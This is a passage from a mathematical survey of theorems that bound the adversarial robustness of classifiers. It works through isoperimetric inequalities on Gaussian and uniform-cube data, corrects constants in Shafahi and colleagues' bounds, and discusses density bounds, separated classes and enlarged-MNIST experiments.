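| 90% | 5.18σ | 3.61σ |
| 99% | 6.07σ | 4.65σ |

Integrating the theorem's bound over ε gives a mean distance to error of at most ε₀ + σ√(π/2), which is 4.29σ when the error rate is 1%. The theorem's formal statement omits a factor of √2 from the first term, but the paper's introduction includes it.

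The theorem has weaker constants but covers many more distributions. These include Gaussian data with unequal variances, where σ is again the largest standard deviation, and uniform data on a sphere of radius r, where σ is about r/√n. The sphere case recovers the result of Gilmer and colleagues up to constants. The theorem also covers densities e^(−v) for which the second derivative of v is at least 1/σ² in every direction. This condition is stronger than log-concavity, which is how Dohmatob's abstract describes it. For example, the density proportional to e^(−|x|) is log-concave but does not satisfy T₂ for any σ.

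The abstract also describes the vulnerable perturbations as "slightly greater than the natural noise level", but the threshold ε₀ is 3σ at 1% error and rises as the classifier improves. For the best classifier of the two Gaussian classes with means 10σ apart, ε₀ is 5.5σ, slightly more than half the distance between the means.

Dohmatob extends the theorem to other ℓp distances by multiplying ε₀ by n^(1/p − 1/2), which is valid for p between 1 and 2 but not for larger p. For example, a classifier might err on a standard Gaussian class with n = 3,072 only when x₁ ≤ −2.33. The extended theorem implies that ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.5 reduce its accuracy on that class to practically zero. Such attacks can lower x₁ by at most 0.5, so the true accuracy under attack is 97%. In Dohmatob's experiments with ℓ∞ attacks on simulated data and MNIST, the accuracy of trained networks did collapse beyond some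 ε. However, a network that adds up weak evidence from many coordinates would behave this way even if other classifiers did not.

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also assumes isoperimetry, meaning here that functions with a small Lipschitz constant rarely take values far from their mean. Under the law, a smooth fit to noisy data needs many more parameters than data points. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about the data to extend the law to classifiers, measuring smoothness by the average distance to the decision boundary.

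### Gaps and heavy tails

When coordinates are independent and identically distributed, their common distribution determines whether ℓ2 concentration is dimension-free. A density of at least b > 0 everywhere on [0, 1] is sufficient. The increasing map from a standard normal variable to a coordinate has slope equal to the normal density divided by the coordinate's density, which is at most 0.40/b. Applying this map to every coordinate stretches ℓ2 distances by at most the same factor, so the Gaussian inequality carries over with σ = 0.40/b. The uniform cube is the case b = 1. With b = 1/2 and an error rate of 1%, the median distance to error is at most 1.86 for every n.

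Any gap in the distribution, however narrow, destroys this property. As with coin flips, the adversary may have to move on the order of √n coordinates across the gap, which takes an ℓ2 distance of order n^(1/4) times the gap's width.

Heavy tails cause a different failure, even for convex sets. Suppose each coordinate exceeds x with probability x^(−3) for every x ≥ 1. Let A be the set of points whose largest coordinate is below its median, which is about 1.13n^(1/3). This set is convex and has measure one half. But a quarter of all points have a largest coordinate above 1.51n^(1/3), so they are at least 0.38n^(1/3) from A.

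Exponential tails are the borderline case. If the coordinates have density e^(−x), a bound independent of n still exists, but the share of points left outside an expansion by ε falls only like e^(−cε) instead of e^(−cε²). Faster decay is impossible even with one coordinate, because expanding the half-line below the median by ε leaves out a share e^(−ε)/2.

| Distribution of each coordinate | Dimension-free for every error set? | For convex error sets? |
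|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Density at least b on an interval, zero outside | Yes | Yes |
| Bounded, with a gap (such as coin flips) | No, order n^(1/4) | Yes |
| Exponential | Yes, with slower decay | Yes, with slower decay |
| Power-law tail | No | No |

For convex functions, e^(−cε²) decay holds exactly when the distribution of each coordinate meets a condition on its tails. For some c > 0 and all positive s and t, the probability that a coordinate exceeds t + s must be at most 2e^(−cs²) times the probability that it exceeds t, and the same bound must hold for the lower tail. Every bounded distribution meets this condition, even if its support has gaps, but the exponential distribution does not.

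## Data uniform on the unit cube

Shafahi and colleagues built their theorem on adversarial images on the dimension-free bound that the uniform cube inherits from the Gaussian inequality.

### From a Gaussian vector to a uniform one

If z is a standard normal number, then Φ(z) is uniform on [0, 1], because Φ(z) ≤ t exactly when z ≤ Φ⁻¹(t), which has probability t. Applying Φ to each coordinate therefore turns a standard Gaussian vector into a uniform point of the cube:

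T(z) = (Φ(z₁), …, Φ(zₙ)).

The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), about 0.40, so T shrinks every ℓ2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.51.

Now take a set A in the cube with volume Φ(a), and let B be the set of Gaussian vectors that T sends into A. The Gaussian measure of B is also Φ(a). If a vector lies within √(2π)ε of B, its image lies within ε of A. The expansion A_ε therefore has at least the measure of B expanded by √(2π)ε, and the Gaussian inequality gives

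vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + √(2π)ε).

This is the isoperimetric lemma of Shafahi and colleagues. For an error set of volume μ below one half, the median distance to error is at most −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√(2π). At an error rate of 1%, this bound is 0.93 for every n. For n = 3,072, that is about 4% of the typical distance between two random points, 22.6. A change of length 0.93 spread evenly over all coordinates moves each one by 0.017, or about 4 of a pixel's 255 brightness steps. The earlier bound, from counting changed coordinates, was 10.8 for the same case.

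The lemma extends to other ℓp distances. For p ≥ 2 the same formula holds, as it did for Gaussian data. For p below 2, the ℓp length can exceed the ℓ2 length by a factor of up to n^(1/p − 1/2), which happens when all the entries are equal. The bound then becomes

vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + √(2π) n^(1/2 − 1/p) ε).

For ℓ1 distance and a 1% error rate, the median distance is at most 0.93√n, or 51 when n = 3,072. Two random points are on average n/3 = 1,024 apart in ℓ1 distance, so the bound is about 5% of that. As p approaches zero, the factor n^(1/p − 1/2) grows without limit, so ℓ0 distance requires Talagrand's bound instead.

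### The theorem for a class

Suppose a classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube. The inputs with other labels then have volume at least 1/2, so their expansion by ε has volume at least Φ(√(2π)ε). If the points of class c are uniform on the cube, at least this share of them are either misclassified or within ε of an input with another label. This lower bound is 89.5% at ε = 0.5 and 99.4% at ε = 1.

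This case is odd if taken literally. If a class is uniform on the whole cube and the classifier assigns its label to at most half of the cube, the classifier mislabels at least half of the class before any attack. Two classes that were both uniform on the cube would also have identical distributions, so no classifier could tell them apart.

It makes more sense to let the data as a whole be uniform and give each true class its own region. Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube, and each label also covers half. The points of class c that have the right label and lie farther than ε from the other label have volume at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε). Since the class has volume 1/2, these safe points make up at most 2(1 − Φ(√(2π)ε)) of it, which is 53% at ε = 0.25, 21% at ε = 0.5 and 1.2% at ε = 1.

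### Three sets of volume one half

We can test how tight the lemma's bound is by comparing it with the expansions of particular sets, starting with the half-cube x₁ ≤ 1/2. Its ε-expansion has volume 1/2 + ε until it fills the cube at ε = 1/2.

The second is the diagonal half-space, which contains the points whose coordinates sum to at most n/2. Moving a point by ε changes (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n by at most ε. Each coordinate has variance 1/12, so this quantity has standard deviation 1/√12, about 0.29, and is nearly normal for large n. The expansion therefore has volume close to Φ(√12 ε), or about Φ(3.46ε).

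A third set appears in Yu (2026), in *An explicit dimension-free isoperimetric plateau in the cube*. It consists of the points with

√(2/n) Σ cos(πxᵢ) ≤ a,

and in high dimension its volume is close to Φ(a). The sum is nearly standard normal because cos(πxᵢ) has mean 0 and variance 1/2. Its gradient has squared length (2π²/n) Σ sin²(πxᵢ), which is close to π² at almost every point of a high-dimensional cube. A move of length ε therefore lowers the sum by about πε at most, and the expansion has volume close to Φ(a + πε). For volume 1/2, a is zero.

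| ε | Lower bound from the lemma | Half-cube | Cosine set, high dimension | Diagonal half-space, high dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.807 |
| 0.5 | 0.895 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.9992 | 0.9997 |

Among these three sets, the half-cube expands least for small ε. The cosine set expands less than the half-cube once ε exceeds about 0.39, and the diagonal half-space does once ε exceeds about 0.43. So the most robust shape depends on the size of the attack, unlike with Gaussian data and ℓ2 distance.

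The half-cube initially grows at exactly the rate given by the lemma's bound. Its boundary is at x₁ = 1/2, which corresponds to z₁ = 0, the only point where Φ reaches its maximum slope of 0.40. The slope falls as the boundary moves away from the middle, but the lemma uses the maximum slope throughout, so its bound becomes loose. At ε = 0.5 the expanded half-cube fills the whole cube, while the bound guarantees only 89.5% of the volume.

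The cosine set expands less than the diagonal half-space because of the function used to define it. Each set contains the points of the cube where a sum Σ g(xᵢ) lies on one side of a threshold, with g(x) = cos(πx) for the cosine set and g(x) = x for the half-space. In high dimension, a move of length ε shifts the threshold by ε√(E g′²/Var g) standard deviations, where E g′² is the mean squared slope of g. The square root equals √12 for g(x) = x. By Wirtinger's inequality, its minimum over all functions on [0, 1] is π, which cos(πx) attains.

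The same difference appears where the boundaries touch the faces of the cube. *On the relative isoperimetric problem for the cube* (2023) notes that any boundary of the smallest possible size must meet the faces at right angles. The cosine surface does so because cos(πxᵢ) has zero slope at xᵢ = 0 and xᵢ = 1, but the diagonal plane does not.

### The simplified formula

To avoid Φ, Shafahi and colleagues replace it with an exponential. For x > 0, the standard normal tail satisfies

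1 − Φ(x) < e^(−x²/2)/(√(2π)x).

Substituting x = √(2π)ε turns x²/2 into πε² and √(2π)x into 2πε. For any set A of volume at least 1/2, this gives

vol(A_ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

In the February 2020 version of the paper, equations 3 to 5, which include the main theorem, have exp(−2πε²) instead. The extra factor of 2 comes from appendix A, which bounds the tail integral of exp(−t²), although the normal density contains exp(−t²/2). The bounds for other ℓp distances need the same correction.

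The printed formula is false in high dimension. At ε = 1.2, the expansion of the diagonal half-space leaves out about 1.61 × 10⁻⁵ of the cube, which exceeds the formula's limit of 1.56 × 10⁻⁵. The ratio between the two grows from there, because the share left out falls like exp(−6ε²) and the limit falls like exp(−6.28ε²). At ε = 2, the share left out is more than twice the limit. The cosine set violates the formula at smaller ε, from about 0.57. At ε = 1, its expansion leaves out 0.084% of the cube, and the limit is 0.030%.

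For uniform data, the correction has a modest practical effect. The printed formula puts 99% of points within 0.70 of any set of volume 1/2, and the corrected formula puts them within 0.95. Using Φ directly gives 0.93. Reaching 99% of points from the cosine set requires a distance of 0.74, so the printed 0.70 cannot be right. The correction matters more for non-uniform classes, where the theorem multiplies the remainder by the density bound U_c. There, it increases the distance needed to offset a very large U_c by a factor of about √2.

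The lemma in terms of Φ and a separate theorem in the same paper are unaffected. The theorem guarantees only that some adversarial example exists. It uses a different tail bound and has the correct exponent.

### Small error sets

An accurate classifier has an error set much smaller than half of the cube, and at small volumes another family of shapes becomes competitive. Each shape contains all points for which k chosen coordinates lie within ℓ2 distance r of zero, with the other coordinates free. With k = 1 this is a slab along one face, with k = 2 a quarter-cylinder along an edge, and with k = 3 an eighth of a ball in a corner, extended through the remaining dimensions. For k = 3 and a volume of 1%, r is 0.267. The set fills half of the cube when expanded to a radius of 0.985, so the median distance to the original set is 0.72.

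The table gives median distances to error for several shapes. The corner balls use the best k for each error rate, which is two, three and six respectively.

| Error rate | Upper limit from the lemma | Slab | Corner ball | Diagonal half-space, high dimension | Cosine set, high dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
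| 0.1% | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Some error sets are more robust than half-spaces here. At a 10% error rate, the quarter-cylinder does better than both the slab and the diagonal cut. At 1%, the eighth-ball and the cosine set also do better than both. A slab is especially poor when errors are rare, because half of the points are within 0.5 of the face it lies on, however thin the slab is.

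At an error rate of 1%, the largest possible median distance in high dimension is therefore between 0.74 and 0.93. For very small error rates, the distance is known to leading order. *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Yu, 2025) gave an upper bound on the smallest boundary measure in high-dimensional product spaces, and *Sharp Small-Volume Isoperimetry from Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Yu, 2026) found its exact rate for small sets. On the cube, a set of small volume v has a boundary measure of at least about πI(v), where I is the Gaussian boundary function from before, and the cosine sets achieve this. The largest median distance for a small error rate μ is then about √(2 ln(1/μ))/π. The lemma has √(2π) in place of π, so its limit is about 25% too high for very rare errors.

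### What is known about the cube's isoperimetric problem

Mathematicians usually ask which set of volume v in the unit cube has the smallest boundary area. Only the part of the boundary inside the cube counts, so a slab against one face has boundary area 1 whatever its thickness. The smallest area, Iₙ(v), is the slowest rate at which a set of volume v can begin to grow. Integrating 1/Iₙ(v) from the error rate to 1/2 gives an upper limit on the median distance to error.

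Hadwiger proved in 1972 that, in every dimension, the half-cube has the smallest boundary of any set of volume 1/2. *Some remarks on isoperimetry of gaussian type* (Barthe and Maurey, 2000) proved the lower bound Iₙ(v) ≥ √(2π)I(v) for every volume v. Integrating this bound gives the lemma of Shafahi and colleagues.

Glaudo (2023), in *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube*, determined when this lower bound is exact. For equality, the map T must stretch fully at the boundary, which happens only where zᵢ = 0 for every coordinate i that the boundary's direction involves. By the Gaussian inequality, the boundary must also be flat in Gaussian space. Only a half-cube cut parallel to a face satisfies both conditions. Glaudo also proved that at every volume strictly between 0 and 1 other than 1/2, the gap between the bound and the smallest possible boundary area persists as n goes to infinity.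 This was surprising because the corresponding gap vanishes on high-dimensional spheres.

The smallest area never increases as n grows, because any set in n dimensions can be extended to n + 1 dimensions by letting the new coordinate take any value. Low-dimensional solutions are therefore also possible error sets for images.

In the square, the set with the smallest boundary inside the square is a quarter-disc for volumes up to 1/π (about 0.318) and a slab from there to 1/2. For the three-dimensional cube, the conjecture is that the best shapes are eighth-balls, quarter-cylinders and slabs. Antonio Ros called it one of the nicest open problems in classical geometry. *Isoperimetric Inequalities on Slabs with applications to Cubes and Gaussian Slabs* (Milman, 2024) confirmed the conjecture for volumes up to 0.1206 and reduced the remaining cases to proving it at two particular volumes. The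 harder one was 1/π, where, according to Ros, a more complicated surface has area 1.017, just above the slab's 1.

*Relative isoperimetry in the three-dimensional cube* (Deng, Li and Liu, 2026) reports a complete proof that the eighth-ball is best up to volume 4π/81, or 0.155, the quarter-cylinder from there to 1/π, and the slab from 1/π to 1/2. Reflecting the cube in its faces turns a best set into a best set on a three-dimensional torus. The remaining candidates on the torus have boundaries with two or three holes, and the proof rules them out at the critical volume 1/π. OpenAI has published a different proof for the equivalent problem on the torus. Integrating the three-dimensional solution gives an upper bound of 0.77 on the median distance at a 1% error rate, compared with 0.93 from the lemma. The eighth-ball reaches only 0.72 because it stops being the best shape once its expansion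 passes 15.5% of the cube.

The analogous conjecture in n dimensions is that the best set is always a neighbourhood of a face of some dimension, or the complement of one. Ros suspected that this was wrong, and Milman showed that it fails for every n ≥ 10. Yu's cosine sets give an explicit reason in high dimension, since below volume 0.0159 they have less boundary than the corner balls in any number of coordinates.

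Slabs do remain optimal for volumes near 1/2. Glaudo proved this for a range of volumes that might shrink to nothing as n grows, and asked whether a single range works for every n. Yu proved that one does, in a preprint written with substantial help from ChatGPT. The proof first shows that any set whose volume is within δ of 1/2 and whose boundary has area at most 1 differs from some slab by at most 40√δ in volume. It then shows that no set within 10⁻⁴ of a slab has a smaller boundary than the slab. Since 40√δ equals 10⁻⁴ when δ = 6.25 × 10⁻¹², the proof covers only volumes within that distance of 1/2. The true range is probably far wider.

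Yu also conjectures that, in the limit of high dimension, the smallest area at each volume v is the minimum of πI(v) and the areas of the corner balls with k from 1 to 6. Slabs would have the smallest area for volumes from 0.318 to 1/2, followed by balls in more and more coordinates as the volume falls to 0.0159. Below that, only sets involving many coordinates would approach the minimum. If the conjecture holds, integrating it shows that the median distance to error is at most 0.46 at a 10% error rate, 0.80 at 1% and 1.05 at 0.1%. At 1%, only the range from 0.74 to 0.80 would remain open.

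### Why the bound is weak for ℓ∞ attacks

The lemma gives the same expression for ℓ∞ distance as for ℓ2. Only values of ε far below 1 are of interest, because an attack of ℓ∞ size 1 can turn any point of the cube into any other. For the common budget of 8/255, the bound implies that a set of volume 0.5 grows to a volume of at least 0.5313.

The bound can be improved only very slightly, because the half-cube grows to just 1/2 + ε, or 53.14%. The adversary may change all n coordinates by ε, which makes ℓ∞ attacks powerful against many trained classifiers, but only the change to x₁ brings a point closer to the half-cube.

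Small error sets can also resist such attacks. If a classifier errs exactly when four particular coordinates are all below 0.316, it errs on 1% of the cube, and an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 raises its error rate to only 1.5%. If it errs when two particular coordinates are both below 0.1, half of all points are more than 0.6 from an error in ℓ∞ distance. For the diagonal half-space of volume 1%, by contrast, the small changes to individual coordinates add up. With n = 3,072, an attack of size 8/255 shifts the sum of the coordinates by six standard deviations and raises the error rate from 1% to 99.99%. Uniform data on the cube therefore allows both very robust and very fragile classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks.

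Shafahi and colleagues point out that the bound is somewhat stronger with many labels. Suppose the data is uniform, the true classes have equal volume and each label covers the same volume as its class. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the lemma implies that at least 6% of each class is at risk with two labels, 13% with ten and 23% with a thousand.

Shafahi and colleagues also find it interesting that their ℓ∞ guarantee is much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. Most of that gap comes from the difference in scale. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate has size 0.018, so a change of 8/255 is nearly twice as large as the coordinate. It expands a half-sphere to about 96% of the surface. If we enlarge the sphere until its coordinates vary as much as the cube's, the same change expands the half-sphere to only 54%.

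## Data in the cube that are not uniform

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so the images of a class are concentrated in a small part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues extend the uniform theorem to such classes by adding a number that measures how concentrated a class is.

### The density bound

The density bound U_c is the largest value of class c's probability density. The density averages 1 over the cube, so U_c is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the class is uniform. If the class occupies a share v of the cube's volume, U_c is at least 1/v.

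Suppose again that a classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube, and call a point safe if everything within ε of it has label c. By the corrected inequality for the uniform cube, the safe points have volume at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) in ℓ2 distance. The density of class c never exceeds U_c, so the share of the class inside the safe region is at most U_c times this volume. At least a share

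1 − U_c exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

of the class is therefore either mislabelled already or within ε of an input with another label. The factor U_c allows for the worst case, in which the class has its highest density throughout the safe region.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the theorem to an adversary who wants one particular wrong label. The set to expand is now that label's region, whose volume V may be far below one half. Expanding it first by ε₀ = √(ln(1/V)/π) compensates for the small volume. At least a share 1 − U_c exp(−πε²) of class c then lies within ε + ε₀ of the target region. For V = 0.001, ε₀ is 1.48 in any number of dimensions, so targeting a label adds little to a perturbation whose size grows like √n, provided V does not shrink as n grows.

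### How quickly the bound becomes empty

The density bound is above zero only if πε² + ln(2πε) exceeds ln U_c, so ε must be larger than roughly √(ln U_c/π). Moderate crowding does little to weaken the bound because U_c enters only through its logarithm. With U_c = 1,000, the bound starts at ε = 1.24. But small restrictions on many coordinates multiply, so if each of the n coordinates of a class covers only a share s of its range, U_c is at least s^(−n).

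| Share of its range that each coordinate uses | Smallest ε with a non-empty bound, n = 3,072 | The same, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.0 | 21.9 |
| 90% | 10.1 | 71.0 |
| 50% | 26.0 | 182 |
| *Typical distance between two uniform points* | *22.6* | *158* |

When the data occupy half of each coordinate's range, U_c is 2^n, and the theorem gives no useful bound for perturbations smaller than the typical distance between two random points of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their paper with attacks of ℓ2 size 10 on photographs. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the bound at ε = 10 is already vacuous if the data leave 0.2% of each coordinate's range unused, about half of one brightness step out of 255.

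The bound for sparse attacks fails in the same way. With U_c = 2^n and n = 3,072, it is vacuous unless the adversary may change about 2,560 of the coordinates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' estimate suggests that real classes are at least this concentrated, with U_c about e^(0.8n) or more for photographs of seeds at 32 × 32 pixels. At that value, the theorem is vacuous unless ε is above 28.

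When the bound is empty, a classifier may be robust or fragile. Suppose class 1 is uniform on the points whose coordinates are all below 1/2, and class 2 on the points whose coordinates are all above 1/2. With n = 3,072, a classifier that thresholds the sum of the coordinates at n/2 makes no mistakes, and nearly every point is more than 13 from its boundary. No classifier can withstand changes of size 13.9, because an adversary can use them to move any point x of class 1 and its counterpart x + (1/2, …, 1/2) in class 2 to their midpoint. The density bound is empty for changes smaller than 26, which is almost twice that size.

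If a classifier errs on 1% of class 1, then half of the class lies within 0.46 of an error, because the class is uniformly distributed on a cube with sides of length 1/2 and the uniform inequality applies inside it. Multiplying by U_c doesn't use the error rate, but it discards this information about how sets expand within the class.

### A guarantee for at least one point

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not involve U_c. If label c covers less than half of the cube, some point of class c has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε whenever the support of the class, the set where its density is positive, has volume at least

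½ exp(−πε²).

The proof expands the support instead of the set of inputs with other labels. Expanded by ε, a set of this volume fills at least half of the cube. The region with label c fills less than half, so the expanded support must contain an input with a different label.

For a class that is uniform on its support, weakening the guarantee to a single point barely relaxes the condition. At ε = 10 and n = 150,528, the support must still contain about 99.8% of each coordinate's range. The result is useful for uneven classes. If a class puts 99% of its probability on a tiny set and spreads the rest over the whole cube, U_c is enormous but the support has volume 1. The guaranteed example may then exist only for points in the thinly spread 1%.

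Shafahi and colleagues find it remarkable that at ε = √n, a cube with sides of 0.043 is large enough to meet the volume requirement. However, √n is the length of the unit cube's diagonal, so an adversary with that budget can turn any input into any other, and the conclusion is true without the theorem.

### Small, separated classes

The example of the two half-size cubes fits a general pattern. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked which data distributions allow a robust classifier. One part of their answer concerns the volume of the classes, and the other concerns the gaps between them.

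They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of very small volume. The term can be confusing because *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, uses "highly-concentrated" for distributions for which adversarial examples must exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this confusion by using "localized" instead.

The first theorem shows that robustness requires localization. Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 and assume that no data lies within ε of its surface. If some classifier has robust error at most δ, then for at least one class, a set of volume at most C e^(−nε) contains all but a fraction δ of the class. Here C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels with that class.

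The proof uses the core of A, the set of points whose whole ε-ball lies inside A. Only points in the core can be both correct and safe, so the core contains at least 1 − δ of some class. Adding a ball of radius ε to every point of the core gives a set that lies inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the n-th root of the volume of such a sum is at least the sum of the n-th roots of the two volumes. Since the volume of A is at most that of the unit ball, the volume of the core is at most (1 − ε)^n times that of A, and (1 − ε)^n is less than e^(−nε).

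This is the safe-region argument in reverse. It is less restrictive than it sounds, because the assumption about the surface already puts all the data in a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is less than e^(−nε) times that of the full ball. Data spread uniformly over that smaller ball would therefore count as localized. The theorem adds information only when the region A is much smaller than the unit ball.

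The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that each class k has a set S_k that contains all but a fraction δ of the class, and that at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2ε of the sets of the other classes. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k and farther than ε from all the other sets. Take a point x in S_k that is farther than 2ε from the other sets. Any point within ε of x is within ε of S_k and farther than ε from the other sets, so it gets label k.

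This proof does not use small volume. In a high-dimensional cube, small volume follows from the separation, because two large sets cannot be far apart. By the uniform inequality, if two sets are more than 20 apart, the smaller has a volume of at most about e^(−318).

No construction can replace the 2ε in the condition with ε, though Pal and colleagues suspect that one different from theirs could. If each of two classes is a single point and the points are 1.5ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, so every classifier fails on at least one of them.

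Two of their examples show how much robustness the condition provides. In the first, the data lies on a sphere. Class 1 occupies a cap around the pole, with angles from the pole distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere. The density at the pole is infinite, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues for spheres is vacuous. A flat cut along the edge of the cap is safe for almost all of class 2, but an attack of size 0.05 still defeats it on half of class 1.

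The second example uses a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. Class 1 fills a very thin slab around x₁ = 0, and class 2 fills one around x₂ = 0. Pal and colleagues build a classifier with a robust error of about 2ε, which is 2% at ε = 0.01. But the slabs cross, and pairing nearby points from the two classes shows that no classifier can have a robust error much below ε. At ε = 0.25, at least a quarter of the data is at risk. This is still a tiny perturbation for n = 3,072, where two random points of the cube are about 45 apart. Knowing that a robust classifier exists therefore means little unless we also know the size of the gaps.

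Pal and colleagues expect natural images to meet the condition, because a small change to a photograph of a dog does not turn it into a photograph of a cat. This is good evidence for gaps at the scale of perturbations that people ignore. But the classifier may still be hard to find because, as Pal and colleagues acknowledge, the sets S_k may be too complicated for any practical method to learn.

They built a classifier for one simple case, in which each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace. It reconstructs an input from a few training images and predicts the most common label among them. On MNIST, it was certifiably robust to some large changes that defeated randomized smoothing, a standard method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The comparison favoured their classifier because they restricted the attacks to the region it certifies.

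*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the idea to ℓ0 attacks with box-shaped decision regions, which proved hard to train on data more complicated than MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) restates the conditions for a general distance and looks for suitable structure inside pretrained networks. However, distances between a network's internal representations are not distances between images. Pal and colleagues tried such representations for CIFAR-10 and left open whether small pixel changes could move them far.

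### Enlarged MNIST

In the table of thresholds, the smallest useful ε grows like √n, the same rate as the typical distance between points, so adding coordinates gives the adversary no relative advantage. Shafahi and colleagues make this exact with a thought experiment that replaces each pixel in MNIST's 28 × 28 images with a b × b block of identical pixels. The lowest robust error any classifier can reach on the enlarged images under ℓ2 attacks of size bε equals the lowest on the originals under attacks of size ε.

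The proof converts classifiers for one image size into classifiers for the other. Given a classifier for enlarged images, we can label a small image by enlarging it first. Enlarging copies each pixel's change b² times, so a change of size ε becomes one of size bε, and the new classifier fails at ε only where the old one fails at bε. Conversely, given a classifier for small images, we can label an enlarged image by averaging each block first, which shrinks a change of size bε to at most ε. Attainable robustness therefore grows by a factor of b. The length of the image as a vector grows by the same factor, so robustness relative to the image stays the same.

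As printed, the theorem covers a single class c and all classifiers, which leaves it without content because a classifier that always answers c never fails on class c. The same proof works for the robust error over all classes, which is the version stated here. Shafahi and colleagues also say that analogous results hold for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 0. The averaging argument works for p ≥ 1, with a factor of b^(2/p), but it fails for ℓ0 because changing one pixel can change a block's average.

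U_c is infinite when b is 2 or more, because images made of constant blocks have no volume in the larger cube. The density bound therefore gives no limit for enlarged MNIST, and the conversion argument proves the theorem. The paper's own explanation, that U_c grows at exactly the rate needed to offset the extra dimensions, is incorrect because U_c is already infinite at b = 2.

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with sides of 28, 56 and 112 pixels, changing only the final fully connected layer to fit the input. They attacked the networks with 100 gradient steps and plotted the share of attacks that succeeded at each ℓ2 size ε. After ordinary training, the networks for larger images were far easier to fool. After adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, the curve's width doubled each time the side length doubled. Each network also went abruptly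 from robust to fragile as ε grew.

The ordinary networks show that a larger input can hurt a trained classifier even when the attainable robustness has not changed. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks are near the fundamental limit, because their curves double in width as the theorem predicts and drop as suddenly as the density bound does. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because the curves would also double if the networks reached only half of the attainable distance at every resolution.

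The height of a measured error curve also does not bound the best possible robust error. The best possible robust error is at most the network's true robust error, but an attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured error may be lower than both.

A second comparison keeps the dimension nearly fixed. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates and MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 have 3,136, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than the MNIST networks, with or without adversarial training. Dimension cannot explain this difference, so it must come from something about the data or the difficulty of learning it.

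Shafahi and colleagues attribute the lower robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with MNIST classifiers, at least partly to a lower U_c. They argue that CIFAR-10 images vary in more complex ways and have pixels that are less correlated. They did not measure U_c, and a lower value would not establish a lower limit on robustness as long as the bound is vacuous for both datasets. The transport bounds that Bhagoji and colleagues computed from samples do not indicate that CIFAR-10 classes are closer together than those of the original MNIST.

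Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the MNIST experiment inconclusive because copying pixels adds no detail. They instead shrank large photographs to several sizes. For a dataset of 30 kinds of food, they measured the mean squared change per coordinate that makes a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell from 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ at 256 × 256.

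The averaging argument suggests that this fall comes from the networks and not from a limit on robustness. A classifier for the larger images could average each 4 × 4 block and pass the result to the 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier should tolerate about as large a change per coordinate as the 64-pixel network does. Its accuracy on clean images would also be limited to that network's.

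### Ways out of the theorem

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several reasons their bounds might not limit a classifier. The most important is that the data may lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the cube, which makes U_c infinite. They reply that one can add a little uniform noise to every pixel, which gives the data positive volume, and then attack the noisy images.

The reply is correct in principle, but the resulting bound is very weak. If a class consists of one image with noise of up to 8/255 in each coordinate, its density is about 16^n. For n = 3,072, the theorem then requires ε above 52, close to the cube's diagonal of 55.4. If the class were a 20-dimensional surface of images with the same noise, it would spread further in only 20 of the 3,072 directions, which would barely lower the threshold.

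Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions, while the images that a standard network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9 vary in about 3,060. They conclude that each class region fills nearly all of the cube, so that every image is close to every class.

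The ten regions do not overlap, however, so they cannot each fill nearly all of the volume. The method is also biased towards a high figure, because it starts from random noise and changes the image only until the network is confident. If small changes are enough, the samples keep most of the noise's variation. The measurement does show that networks confidently label vast numbers of inputs that do not look like natural images.

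A classifier that could answer "don't know" would not have to label such inputs, so each real label could cover only a tiny region around its own class. Shafahi and colleagues reply that an adversary can still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" region. If a refusal counts as a failure, the theorem applies without change, because it treats every answer other than c as a failure. If only a wrong label counts, the set to expand contains only the inputs given other real labels. That set may have almost no volume, in which case the theorem gives no useful limit. How much the "don't know" option helps depends on the harm a refusal does, which may be much less than the harm of a mistake when a person can check the rejected images.

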